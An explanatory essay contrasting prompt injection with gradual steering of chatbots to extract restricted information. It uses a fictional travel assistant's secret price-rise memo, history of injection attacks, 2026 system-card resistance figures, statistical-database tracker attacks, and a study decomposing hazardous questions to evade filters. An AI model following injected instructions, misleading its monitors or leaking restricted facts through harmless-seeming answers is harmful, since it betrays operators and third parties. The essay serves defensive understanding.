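# Prompt injection and the gradual steering of chatbots toward restricted information

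## What does a deployed chatbot hold that users should not learn?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots that companies and public bodies now offer to customers or staff run on a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. The operator, the organisation that deploys the chatbot and sets its rules, usually supplements what the model learned in training with instructions, company documents, and perhaps a connection to a booking system or customer database. Some of this is restricted information, which is anything the chatbot can draw on that the operator does not want the current user to learn.

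Users can seek restricted information through prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. They can also use steering, a series of ordinary-looking questions meant to draw the information out without telling the model to break its rules. Neither method can extract information the chatbot cannot access, so the risk depends largely on what the operator has given it access to, and why.

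### A booking assistant and a memo

A fictional travel company has a booking assistant on its website that answers questions about flights and packages and can look things up in a store of company documents. Someone on the pricing team copied a whole folder into that store so that the assistant could quote current fares, and the folder happened to include an internal memo giving the week in which the company will raise its prices. The company has not announced the increase, and customers who knew the week would rush to book just before it.

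The price rise will fall in one of 64 possible weeks. An outsider has no reason to favour any of them, so a blind guess has about a 1.6% chance of being right. The assistant may discuss current prices with anyone, but it must not reveal the week of the rise. Because the protected fact is a single week, a reply can reveal it without quoting the memo.

### One stream of text

When a customer types a question, the operator's software sends it to the model as part of a longer text. This text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which for the travel company might be a page on tone and refunds plus the order to keep quiet about the date. The conversation so far follows. The model retains nothing between turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply), so the software resends the earlier exchange each time.

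Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a document store and gives them to the model to answer from. *Exploiting the Shadows* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a medical version in which a parent asks what to do about a son who has been coughing for a day. The software searches a database of medical records for entries close to the question. In the paper's set-up, it puts two retrieved documents into the prompt ahead of the question, and the model uses them to write its advice. The records contain patients' private information, and the parent has no access to them, but the model has the retrieved ones word for word.

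Where the software puts the passages affects how long they stay. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes a system that puts them in the system prompt, where the software can swap them for new ones as the conversation moves on. If the software puts them in the user's message instead, they remain in the conversation history. An assistant built that way that fetched the pricing memo at the first turn would still have it at the tenth, when the customer had moved on to baggage, unless the software had cut the oldest messages to save room. Even if the software swaps the passages, the assistant's earlier replies stay in the history, along with any information from the memo that they contain.

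Tool results also go into the text. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a seat search, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text.

OpenAI publishes the exact message format for its gpt-oss models. Each message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. (What most people call the system prompt goes under "developer".) The software writes a marker that opens the message, the role, a marker that begins the content, the content itself and a closing marker. The next message follows directly. One worked example contains, in order, general settings, an instruction to use a friendly tone, a list of weather functions, a user's question about San Francisco, the model's request to call a function, and the result, which is sunny and 20 degrees. The example stops just after the marker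 that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there. Before any of this reaches the model, the software turns all of it, including the markers, into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works on. The marker that opens a message is token number 200006.

The operator's order and the customer's question reach the model as parts of the same sequence, with different labels. OpenAI ranks the roles, from system at the top to tool at the bottom, and the model is supposed to apply that ranking when instructions conflict. But this is learned behaviour, and nothing in the model's design forces it to comply. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. On this view,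 training a model to rank its instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

Telephone engineers once had a similar problem. Control signals and voices travelled on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tones could give commands to the network. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the fix, a redesign called Signaling System 7 that moved the commands to a separate channel and became standard in the 1980s. Current language models have no such separate channel. Adding one would solve only part of the travel company's problem, because the model could still answer from the memo, whichever channel it came through.

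### Four kinds of restricted information

The operator's instructions are one kind of information that users should not learn. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, lists the main risks in applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, describes a banking chatbot whose system prompt contains the daily transaction limit ($5,000) and the most a customer may borrow ($10,000). An operator can move figures like these, and above all passwords, out of the prompt and into systems the model does not access. The instructions themselves have to stay in the prompt because the model must read them to follow them.

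OWASP advises against treating the system prompt as a secret. Over time, users can work out many of a chatbot's rules from what it will and will not do. Some of this visibility is deliberate. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A customer of the travel company could therefore properly learn that the assistant will not discuss future prices.

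The memo is a business document, like a draft contract or a supplier's rates. Business documents are the easiest kind to put out of reach because the operator can leave the file out of the store, or have the retrieval software skip it for users without permission, so that the model never receives it. This works less well when a page customers need also contains information they must not have. It can also fail when several client companies share a system, where attackers may be able to infer things about another client's documents even with login checks in place, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP.

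Other people's personal data can sit in a document store or in the model itself, and Zhou and colleagues treat the two as separate problems. For records in a store, the software can fetch only the entries that belong to the logged-in user. That is simple for a bank balance, but it doesn't work for the medical assistant described above if it is designed to advise one patient from the records of others. Its operator would have to remove identifying details from the records before adding them to the store. Names, email addresses and phone numbers that a model learned during training are harder to protect, because the operator has no record to withhold. Zhou and colleagues tested for these by asking models directly about people whose details were known to be in the training data, with no document store involved.

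Hazardous knowledge learned in training, such as how to make a chemical weapon, raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An operator that rents a model over the internet cannot edit the weights to delete a topic. Only the model's developer can try, so the operator mostly relies on the model to refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to decline to produce anything that would give real help to people trying to make dangerous chemicals or biological weapons, even when the person asking probably has an honest purpose such as vaccine research, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high.

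In such cases, the developer usually draws the line. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 post, describes hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override. A travel company that builds a booking assistant on one of these models takes on the same restrictions, even if no customer asks about nerve agents.

### Rules and access controls

The easiest way to keep a chatbot off a subject is to add a sentence to the system prompt. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells Claude, without explaining why, not to discuss current weather conditions even if a customer asks. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a new employee would, by assuming that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative information about delays, and telling the customer that it can't discuss this.

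All of this depends on the model's judgement. The model has to recognise that a question is about the weather, which is easy when a passenger asks whether it is raining in Denver but harder when she asks whether to expect a bumpy landing. OpenAI similarly instructs its models to follow the spirit as well as the letter of instructions that carry more authority. This is a sensible way to handle orders that nobody could write out in full, but a rule applied this way works only when the model judges correctly.

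An access control is a check that software outside the model performs before releasing any data. The software looks up which account is logged in and what that account may see, so the wording of the question doesn't affect the result. In one of OWASP's examples, a system prompt tells the model to answer any request for information about another user with a fixed apology. If that instruction is the only protection, the model may still have access to the other user's record, and it has to follow the instruction every time. With an access control on the database, the query returns only the records of the person asking, so the model couldn't reveal anyone else's even if it ignored all its instructions.

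OWASP says the model must not decide who may see what, whether through the system prompt or otherwise. The 2026 edition of its list also warns about "hidden context", which includes tool descriptions and policy text as well as the system prompt. SC Media reports the advice to developers, which is to assume that users could discover such material and never to rely on it as the only control. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training vendor's summary of the new category, also counts retrieved passages as hidden context, which would include the pricing memo.

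Steve Wilson, who founded the list, likewise argues in the OWASP (2026) announcement that companies should expect AI to fail or be fooled some of the time and should put enforceable limits on what it can access. David C relays a short version of the idea from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. An assistant talking to an anonymous customer would then have access only to what that customer is allowed to see.

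For passwords and other people's bank records this seems plainly right, and a rule in the system prompt is a poor substitute. But such access controls work on whole files, records and functions, so they cannot let an assistant discuss today's fares while withholding next season's if both are in the same paragraph. When information users need is mixed with information they should not learn, operators tend to fall back on rules, which can at least express the distinction, even if the model follows them unreliably.

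The travel company, by contrast, could have set its retrieval software to skip the memo for everyone except staff, because customers don't need it. The assistant would then have had no access to the date unless another document in the store revealed it, such as a note to the call centre about extra shifts that week. Instead, the company's system prompt tells the assistant to discuss current prices and never to reveal the date of the rise. Whenever a customer's question about fares is close enough to the memo's subject, the software fetches the memo and places it in the same text as the question.

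## How does prompt injection differ from steering by ordinary questions?

The chatbot receives the memo and the customer's question in the same text. A customer who wants the date of the price rise can try injection, by typing an instruction that overrides the company's order to keep it secret, or steering, by asking ordinary questions about fares until the replies reveal the week.

Developers now publish detailed figures on how well their models resist injection. The attacks in those tests all try to give the model new instructions, so a model with an excellent score may still be easy to steer with ordinary questions.

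### From a translation prank to hidden instructions

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that text given to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could divert it from its task. He told the model to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an order to output a taunt instead, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain such tricks.

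A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a half-written database command. If the visitor types database code where a name should go, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as code.

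Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two slots, and that attacks placed in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought this separation would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on the models of the time.

Willison's original post also describes how he got GPT-3 to output its own prompt, with part of it translated into Spanish. Within days, users did the same to a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up had released to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. The bot disclosed its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work in the "we" form. Users also got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

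Perez and Ribeiro (2022) gave the two kinds of result their usual names, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) defines goal hijacking as a user's input P leading the model to pursue a goal G′ instead of the goal G set by the operator's system prompt S. Prompt leaking is the unauthorised disclosure of S. A leak of the travel company's system prompt would tell the customer that a price rise is coming, but not the week, which is in the memo. To get the week by injection, she would have to hijack the assistant's goal and make it print the memo.

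All these attackers typed their instructions into the chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the chatbot but puts instructions in a web page or an email. When someone else's assistant fetches that page or email during a legitimate task, the instructions become part of the text the model reads, and the model may follow them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on applications they had built for the purpose and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. They did most of the experiments by hand, according to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), so their work showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

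### Definitions that disagree

According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a direct injection occurs when a user's input alters the model's behaviour in unintended or unexpected ways, whether or not the user meant it to. An indirect injection comes through external sources such as websites and files.

OWASP's August 2026 list keeps prompt injection in first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* paraphrases the current definition as user input that alters a model's intended behaviour. The security vendor Invicti (2026) reports that the entry now also includes attacks that cross between media, such as text and images, and attacks that persist in a system's memory. Sensitive information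 disclosure is a separate entry, in second place. Listing them separately makes sense for the travel company, because the assistant can reveal the date while behaving exactly as its operator intended and answering questions about fares.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre defines prompt injection as what developers do when they join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. By this definition, the travel company has the vulnerability before anyone attacks it.

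Sources also disagree about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. An earlier OWASP text, *LLM01*, treated "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as two names for the same thing. The 2025 text defines jailbreaking as a form of injection that gets a model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. In *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, whereas an injection makes a user's text look like an instruction from the system.

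Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easier to tell apart by whose rule the attacker wants to get around. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its training or filters forbid, such as directions for a nerve agent. If only a travel company's system prompt forbids the model to name the week in which the company will raise its prices, a customer who overrides that prompt has carried out an injection without a jailbreak. OpenAI makes much the same distinction in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it tests the two separately.

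### Confusable deputies and ranked instructions

Prompt injection works because the model processes everything it receives as a single stream of text. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview. The model is only supposed to assess the CV, but it follows the instruction.

Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer privileges can trick it into using its privileges for them. The booking assistant is an example because it can read the memo and the customer can't. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy. David C argues, however, that a language model is "inherently confusable", so operators can make attacks less likely or less damaging but can't rule them out.

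Developers try to make successful prompt injections less likely by training models to rank their sources of instruction. OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-4o Mini in July 2024, and The Verge's *OpenAI’s latest model will block the ‘ignore all previous instructions’ loophole* presented it as a fix for the crude attacks that had become a joke online. With that training, the booking assistant should follow the company's order over the customer's and give no authority to instructions it finds in a web page.

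To train this behaviour, OpenAI now generates attacks with GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Astra was trained against GPT-Red to resist malicious instructions and still finish the legitimate task.

The ranking can only settle conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't help the model with a message that contains no instruction to break a rule.

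### What the 2026 system cards measured

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document reporting tests of the new model, OpenAI covered two kinds of attack. In direct attacks, a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. In indirect attacks, the malicious instructions are in third-party content. Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.99% of the direct attacks and 99.79% of the indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had resisted 96.23% of the indirect attacks. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

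OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and these tests, so some of Astra's score may come from practice against the same kind of opponent. An outside test by the security company Gray Swan gave a less favorable result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competitions through which Gray Swan collects injections. Using 1,810 attacks from this source, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27.0% against Sol.

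In its card for Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, without extra safeguards. This rate can't be compared directly with Astra's, which is about four times as high, because the two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic's version contained 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked across several models. Sol's rate on that version was 20.0%, which differed by seven percentage points from its rate on the other version.

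Both sets consist of attacks that people had already written. Anthropic warns that results from fixed collections can be falsely reassuring, because a model may resist every familiar attack and still fail against a new one. It therefore also runs tests in which the attacker refines its attempts over many tries. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. A scenario counts as breached if at least one attempt succeeded.

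| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios breached | Breached with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Browsing the web | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

Attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in the coding and graphical-interface tests, but in very different numbers of scenarios. In the graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. In coding, about 45 of 8,000 succeeded, across 13 scenarios. Operators whose systems resemble a breached scenario therefore face a much higher risk than the average suggests, while others may face almost none.

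The improvement within a few months is large. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, in 81 of the 129 browsing scenarios without safeguards. With safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its hopeful title from that result, but also mentions OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Some doubt remains because, if 2.3% of such scenarios were in fact vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still show no breach about one time in twenty.

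In this card, Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the tool results a model processes, so its figures cover only indirect attacks. The travel company's customer types into the chat window, so the figure closest to her case is OpenAI's 99.99%. That figure is good evidence that a crude order to hand over the memo would fail against Astra, but it is no evidence of what would happen if she asked whether to book now or wait.

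### Four differences

Injection exploits the fact that models do not reliably separate instructions from data, while steering exploits the assistant's ordinary job of answering questions from the documents it has. If a model applied the ranking of instructions perfectly, every injection against it would fail, but steering could still work. A customer who asks whether today's fare will still hold at the end of the month hasn't given an order, so there are no conflicting instructions to rank. The company's rule still outranks her question, but the model must still judge whether the rule covers it. If it judges wrongly, it can reveal restricted information without having disobeyed anyone.

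The messages also look different. An injection usually contains an instruction that contradicts the operator's, so someone with the system prompt and that one message could point to the offending words. An attacker may hide or disguise those words, but they have to be there for the model to follow them. In steering, each message could have come from any customer. OpenAI encounters a similar difficulty in its tests on self-harm and violence, where a user's harmful intent is typically not clear from any single message but may be clear from the whole conversation.

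Some results from Anthropic's tests on election misuse suggest that a request is harder to handle when it is spread over several turns. Opus 5 declined all 300 prohibited requests sent as single messages. In 120 simulated conversations where the user escalated step by step, it responded appropriately 91% of the time. The scenarios and scoring differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of spreading a request out. The conversations also involved forbidden content, such as help with cloning an official's voice, whereas a steering user is looking for a fact that the operator wants to withhold.

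It is easier to tell whether an injection has succeeded. The model either sent the email that the attacker's hidden text called for or it didn't, and in Anthropic's browsing test a program checks. Steering succeeds when the user has learned something, which may not be visible in any single reply. If the assistant states the week, the leakage is explicit and anyone can see it. The leakage is implicit if the assistant recommends booking before a certain month, then declines to guarantee fares after it, and a customer combines the two replies to narrow 64 possible weeks to a handful. How much she learned also depends on what she knew beforehand. Glukhov and colleagues, who formalize the distinction between explicit and implicit leakage, therefore measure what the questioner can infer.

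This is why attack success rates for injection and steering shouldn't be plotted on the same chart. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the model followed the attacker's instructions. For steering, a researcher must decide how much narrowing counts as a success, and a stricter threshold will give a lower rate from the same conversations.

An injection contains an instruction that a filter, a separate check that blocks a message or a reply, can try to detect. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results for text that looks like an instruction, and in some products it adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. Such checks are far from perfect. David C advises against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. Willison's 2022 post includes an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text also includes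 an instruction for the AI detector to report that nothing happened.

Even a perfect detector of instructions would not block steering, because the messages contain no rogue instruction. A filter would instead have to check the chatbot's replies, using the protected fact and a record of what earlier replies had already revealed about it. If it checked only the latest reply, it would pass a remark about fares in May that, combined with the earlier replies, gives the fact away.

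### Hard cases

An injection is an attempt to change the rules the model is following, while steering leaves those rules in place and relies on the model misjudging what they cover. Some messages are hard to classify using this distinction.

A case from 2022 shows that a prompt injection need not sound like an attack. Willison reposted a user's remark about a Google chatbot that was supposed to discuss only dogs. The user had found that it would discuss other subjects if she proposed adding something about dogs at the end so that it counted. Her request was friendly and didn't tell the chatbot to ignore anything. But she proposed a new rule in place of the operator's and the chatbot followed it, so Willison was right to file the remark under prompt injection.

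#### A false claim of authority

Suppose the customer falsely says that she works on the pricing team and needs to confirm the date. Her message doesn't order the assistant to break a rule, but the travel company's system prompt forbids revealing the date to anyone, so she is asking for an exception that only the operator could grant. Her message therefore counts as prompt injection. In OpenAI's ranking, a user's message has only a user's authority, whatever the user claims to be, so a model that applies the ranking will refuse.

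If the prompt had instead told the assistant to give the date to staff only, the same message would not conflict with it. The assistant would be following its instructions, but acting on false information. Better training in ranking instructions would not help. The model cannot check who is typing, so the company would need to add a login.

#### A hypothetical

A customer might ask when a company like this one would raise its prices, if it were going to. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* associates jailbreaks with forbidden requests disguised as harmless ones. This question resembles such a request, but a curious person might also ask it about any travel firm. If the model answers from general knowledge of the travel trade, nothing leaks, but if the memo is in the text it was given and influences the answer, the supposedly invented date may be the real one. The question is the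 same in both cases, so this is steering, and a filter that read only the question could not tell whether the answer would leak anything.

Steering becomes prompt injection when a fictional scenario replaces the operator's rule with another one. For example, a customer may set up a game in which the assistant plays an employee who has no secrets, and then ask for the restricted date.

#### A request to summarise

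People routinely ask chatbots to summarise documents. If a customer asks for a summary of the company's information on fares and the software has fetched the memo, the assistant may include the date because it is the memo's main point. The customer may not know that the memo exists.

Yet the same kind of request is a standard way to extract a system prompt. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* gives an example of prompt leaking in which the attacker asks a text-correction tool to check the spelling of its own prompt and print it. The attacker never tells the tool to disregard anything, and the request works because correcting text is the tool's normal task. The two cases differ in which text the user asks about. Asking a tool to correct the operator's instructions treats them as material to process instead of instructions to follow, and this confusion between instructions and data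 makes injection possible. The operator did invite questions about the fare documents, so the fault there lies in what the software fetched.

#### A yes/no question

A customer who asks whether the price will rise in the first half of the 64 weeks is openly asking about something the rule covers, so the assistant should decline to answer. Her question contains no instruction, and calling it injection would stretch the word to cover any question the operator dislikes. It hardly fits the usual idea of steering either, because it is not disguised. It becomes steering when she approaches the same point through something the assistant may discuss, such as whether a particular fare will still be on sale in June. A true yes or no to either question could narrow the possible weeks to 32 and double her chance of guessing correctly from 1.6% to 3.1%. A filter that searched replies for wording from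 the memo would not catch a "yes".

#### A curious user

Suppose a customer planning a family holiday asks the chatbot what the fare is, whether it tends to go up, whether she should wait for her sister to confirm, and how late she can safely book. She wants a cheap flight and doesn't know that the company has a secret. A competitor's analyst could type the same questions in the same order and get the same replies. Both conversations would reveal the secret, and nobody could tell from the transcripts which person was the analyst.

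### Where they meet, and whether intent matters

One conversation can contain both methods. A user may ask harmless questions to learn what the assistant won't discuss, then write an override aimed at that rule. Or she may steer for ten turns, then falsely claim that the assistant has already agreed to talk about next season's fares. Because that claim is about the rules, it begins to work as an injection, even though it reads like another polite message. In such conversations, labelling each message makes more sense than labelling the whole exchange.

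Published definitions of prompt injection differ on whether it has to be intentional. Anthropic's refers to a malicious instruction, and OWASP's earlier text described an attacker manipulating the model. OWASP's 2025 text no longer requires intent for direct injection, and David C's definition never did. Dropping the requirement makes practical sense because a model that confuses data with instructions will do so whether or not anyone planned it, as when a user pastes in a document containing instructions meant for another reader. A developer who addressed only deliberate cases would leave the underlying flaw in place, since the model handles both kinds in the same way.

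The question is harder for steering, because only the user's aim separates the analyst from the woman with the sister. If the definition left out the aim, "steering" would cover every conversation in which somebody learned restricted information by accident, but operators often can't tell a user's aim from the transcript. A chatbot that tried to guess motives would also turn away honest customers, since most people who ask about future fares just want to know when to book.

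Intent should be part of the definition of steering but not of how it is measured. Steering is deliberate, so a company should have evidence of intent before suspending an account for it. Disclosure depends on the replies and what a reader could work out from them, so the company can test for it without knowing why anyone asked. A tester who plays the customer still needs a goal to steer towards, and a clumsy or impatient tester will make an assistant look safer than it is.

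## How do harmless answers add up to a disclosure?

Long before chatbots, census offices and hospitals had to release figures about groups of people while keeping each person's record private. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) shows how this can fail. Suppose an electrical engineering department has one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of all the department's professors and the total for the men, anyone can subtract the second from the first to get her salary, although neither total is about her alone.

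A chatbot's replies can combine in the same way. Totals are easier to study than replies because they follow exact arithmetic, so the database researchers could show precisely how a disclosure happens and which rules fail to stop it.

### One professor's salary

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how to get round the obvious rule of refusing questions about very small groups. Its example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database gives no totals for groups of fewer than two or more than ten people. The upper limit is there because anyone could otherwise subtract the total for eleven people from the total for all twelve to find the remaining person's figure.

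Suppose someone knows that Dodd is the college's only female professor of computer science and wants to know her salary. The database blocks a direct query because the group contains only one person, so the questioner asks about two larger groups instead.

| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference (Dodd) | 1 | $15,000 |

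The rule permits both questions. Denning and colleagues call the group of four a tracker, and this one works only for Dodd. They also describe general trackers, which work for anyone in the database. At the college, the seven men form one. The men earn $104,000 in total and the women $90,000, so the whole staff earns $194,000. The questioner then asks for two more totals. The men plus any female computer science professors earn $119,000. The women plus any female computer science professors still earn $90,000, because Dodd is already among the women. These two totals add up to $209,000, which is $15,000 more than the whole staff earns. The extra $15,000 is what Dodd earns, since she is the only person in both groups.

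Raising the minimum group size adds little protection. With a minimum of four, the college's database answers only for groups of four to eight people, but a slightly longer calculation still reveals that Dodd gave $50 to political causes. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would ruin a database for statistical work without securing its records. They also found that a database is more likely to have a tracker when the people in it are more varied, and such databases are the most useful to researchers.

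Denning and Schlorer reviewed the remedies proposed by 1983. One was to refuse any question whose group shares too many people with an earlier group. This stops trackers, but once the database has given a total for the whole staff, it has to refuse almost everything else. Software can instead record every answer and check whether the next one would let someone work out a single person's figure. Denning and Schlorer thought this might be practical for small databases, although users could still learn approximate salaries. A database can also add random noise to its answers, but it has to give the same answer each time a question is repeated, because otherwise a user could average out the noise.

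Any of these methods would be harder to apply to a chatbot. Software can compute what a set of totals reveals because each total is a sum over known records. Nobody has a comparable formula for what three replies about flights in May reveal, and the chatbot may word its reply differently for the second customer who asks.

### Classifying a collection of unclassified facts

Facts can become sensitive in combination, so officials in the United States may classify a compilation even if every item in it is unclassified. Under NASA's version of this rule, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The regulation cites the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set out a uniform system for protecting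 national security information, as part of its authority. An earlier order contained much the same clause, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had told Navy classifiers to give compilations more attention.

Classifying a compilation of unclassified items looks odd at first. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter also published as an article in 1992, begins by granting that it might seem obvious that unclassified items stay unclassified when combined. It adds that secrecy is costly, so officials should use it only for information they can actually keep from an adversary.

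If an adversary can get all the items, classifying the government's own compilation won't stop him from making another. Classifying the compilation helps when the items are hard to find and match, or when at least one of them is hard to obtain. Otherwise, officials would do better to identify and classify the item that completes the disclosure.

The travel company has the same choice. Its document store might contain a staffing note about a busy week at the call centre, a delivery date for new brochures, and the last day an old discount code works. A customer could reasonably ask about any of these, but together they may point to the week of the price rise. Withholding one might be enough to protect the date, but the company would have to notice the connection first. A chatbot makes it easier for customers to notice it before the company does, because the software searches the whole store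 and the model will put related facts together for anyone who asks.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden knowledge

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this older thinking to language models. It compares current safety work to the early years of data privacy, when organisations removed names from records and wrongly assumed that nobody could identify the people in them. Others identified those people by combining the records with further data.

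Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One, the security adversary, wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each input has a set of forbidden outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the reply is in that set and 0 otherwise. A model is secure if no input lets the attacker score 1. Jailbreaks and prompt injection both fit this description.

An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care whether the model states it. In one of the paper's examples, a person plans to cheat elderly people. He can ask which scams are common and how people come to trust a stranger, which are questions a worried daughter or a social worker might also ask. A model could answer all of them without giving a forbidden reply, and he would still be better prepared.

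Steering usually fits the inferential description, although a test for forbidden outputs will still catch it when the leakage is explicit.

To score an inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's belief in the right answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

Here p is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit is the information in a true answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, it grows ninefold. The base-2 logarithm of 9 is about 3.17, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 2.85 bits.

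The first factor, p(after), keeps the score low when the attacker still thinks the right answer is unlikely. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, so the logarithm alone would give both cases the same score. But an attacker who gives the right answer a probability of 0.009 will still almost certainly get it wrong, and multiplying by 0.009 reduces the score to 0.03 bits.

This weighting has an odd effect when the questioning is gradual. Suppose the analyst from a rival travel company asks a series of yes/no questions, and each true answer halves the number of possible weeks.

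| Answers so far | Weeks still possible | Belief in the right week | Total leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.3% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 6.00 |

After three answers she is halfway to learning the date, yet the measure has reached only 0.38 bits of an eventual 6. A tester who stopped there would report that the assistant leaked almost nothing. The measure describes the harm an attacker could do at a given moment well, but it is a poor early warning. An operator who wants one should also count the remaining possibilities.

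### An experiment with blocked questions

Glukhov and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept 744 questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged as unsafe, so the filters would have blocked an answer to a user who asked any of them directly. Multiple choice suits the measure because the probabilities an attacking model assigns to the options show its belief in each one.

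Three smaller models played the attacker. They were allowed at most six exchanges with a larger model and tried only questions they were initially unsure about. An attacking model broke the blocked question into ordinary-looking ones, asked each in a new conversation, and used the replies to choose an answer. Because the conversations were separate, a filter never received the whole series.

The four larger models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, a version of Llama with extra training in refusal, and another that had gone through unlearning, a process meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Filters checked the questions and the replies, and the attacker received nothing if a filter flagged either one. For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its request until the other model complies.

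On average, the ordinary-looking questions produced more leakage than PAIR and set off the filters less often. They also turned more of the attackers' wrong answers into right ones. On one question about anthrax spores, the attacking model initially gave the right answer a probability of 10% and a wrong answer 84%. After three factual questions about biology, it gave the right answer 98.5%, a leakage of about 3.25 bits. PAIR's first attempt set off a filter. Its second presented the request as beneficial research and passed, which raised the probability of the right answer to 80%, a leakage of 2.4 bits.

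More surprisingly, the questioning method still worked about as well against unlearning, which had cut the model's score on the full set of hazardous questions from 66.0% to 37.5% (guessing among four options would give 25%). A likely reason is that the smaller questions drew on general science that unlearning had left intact, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

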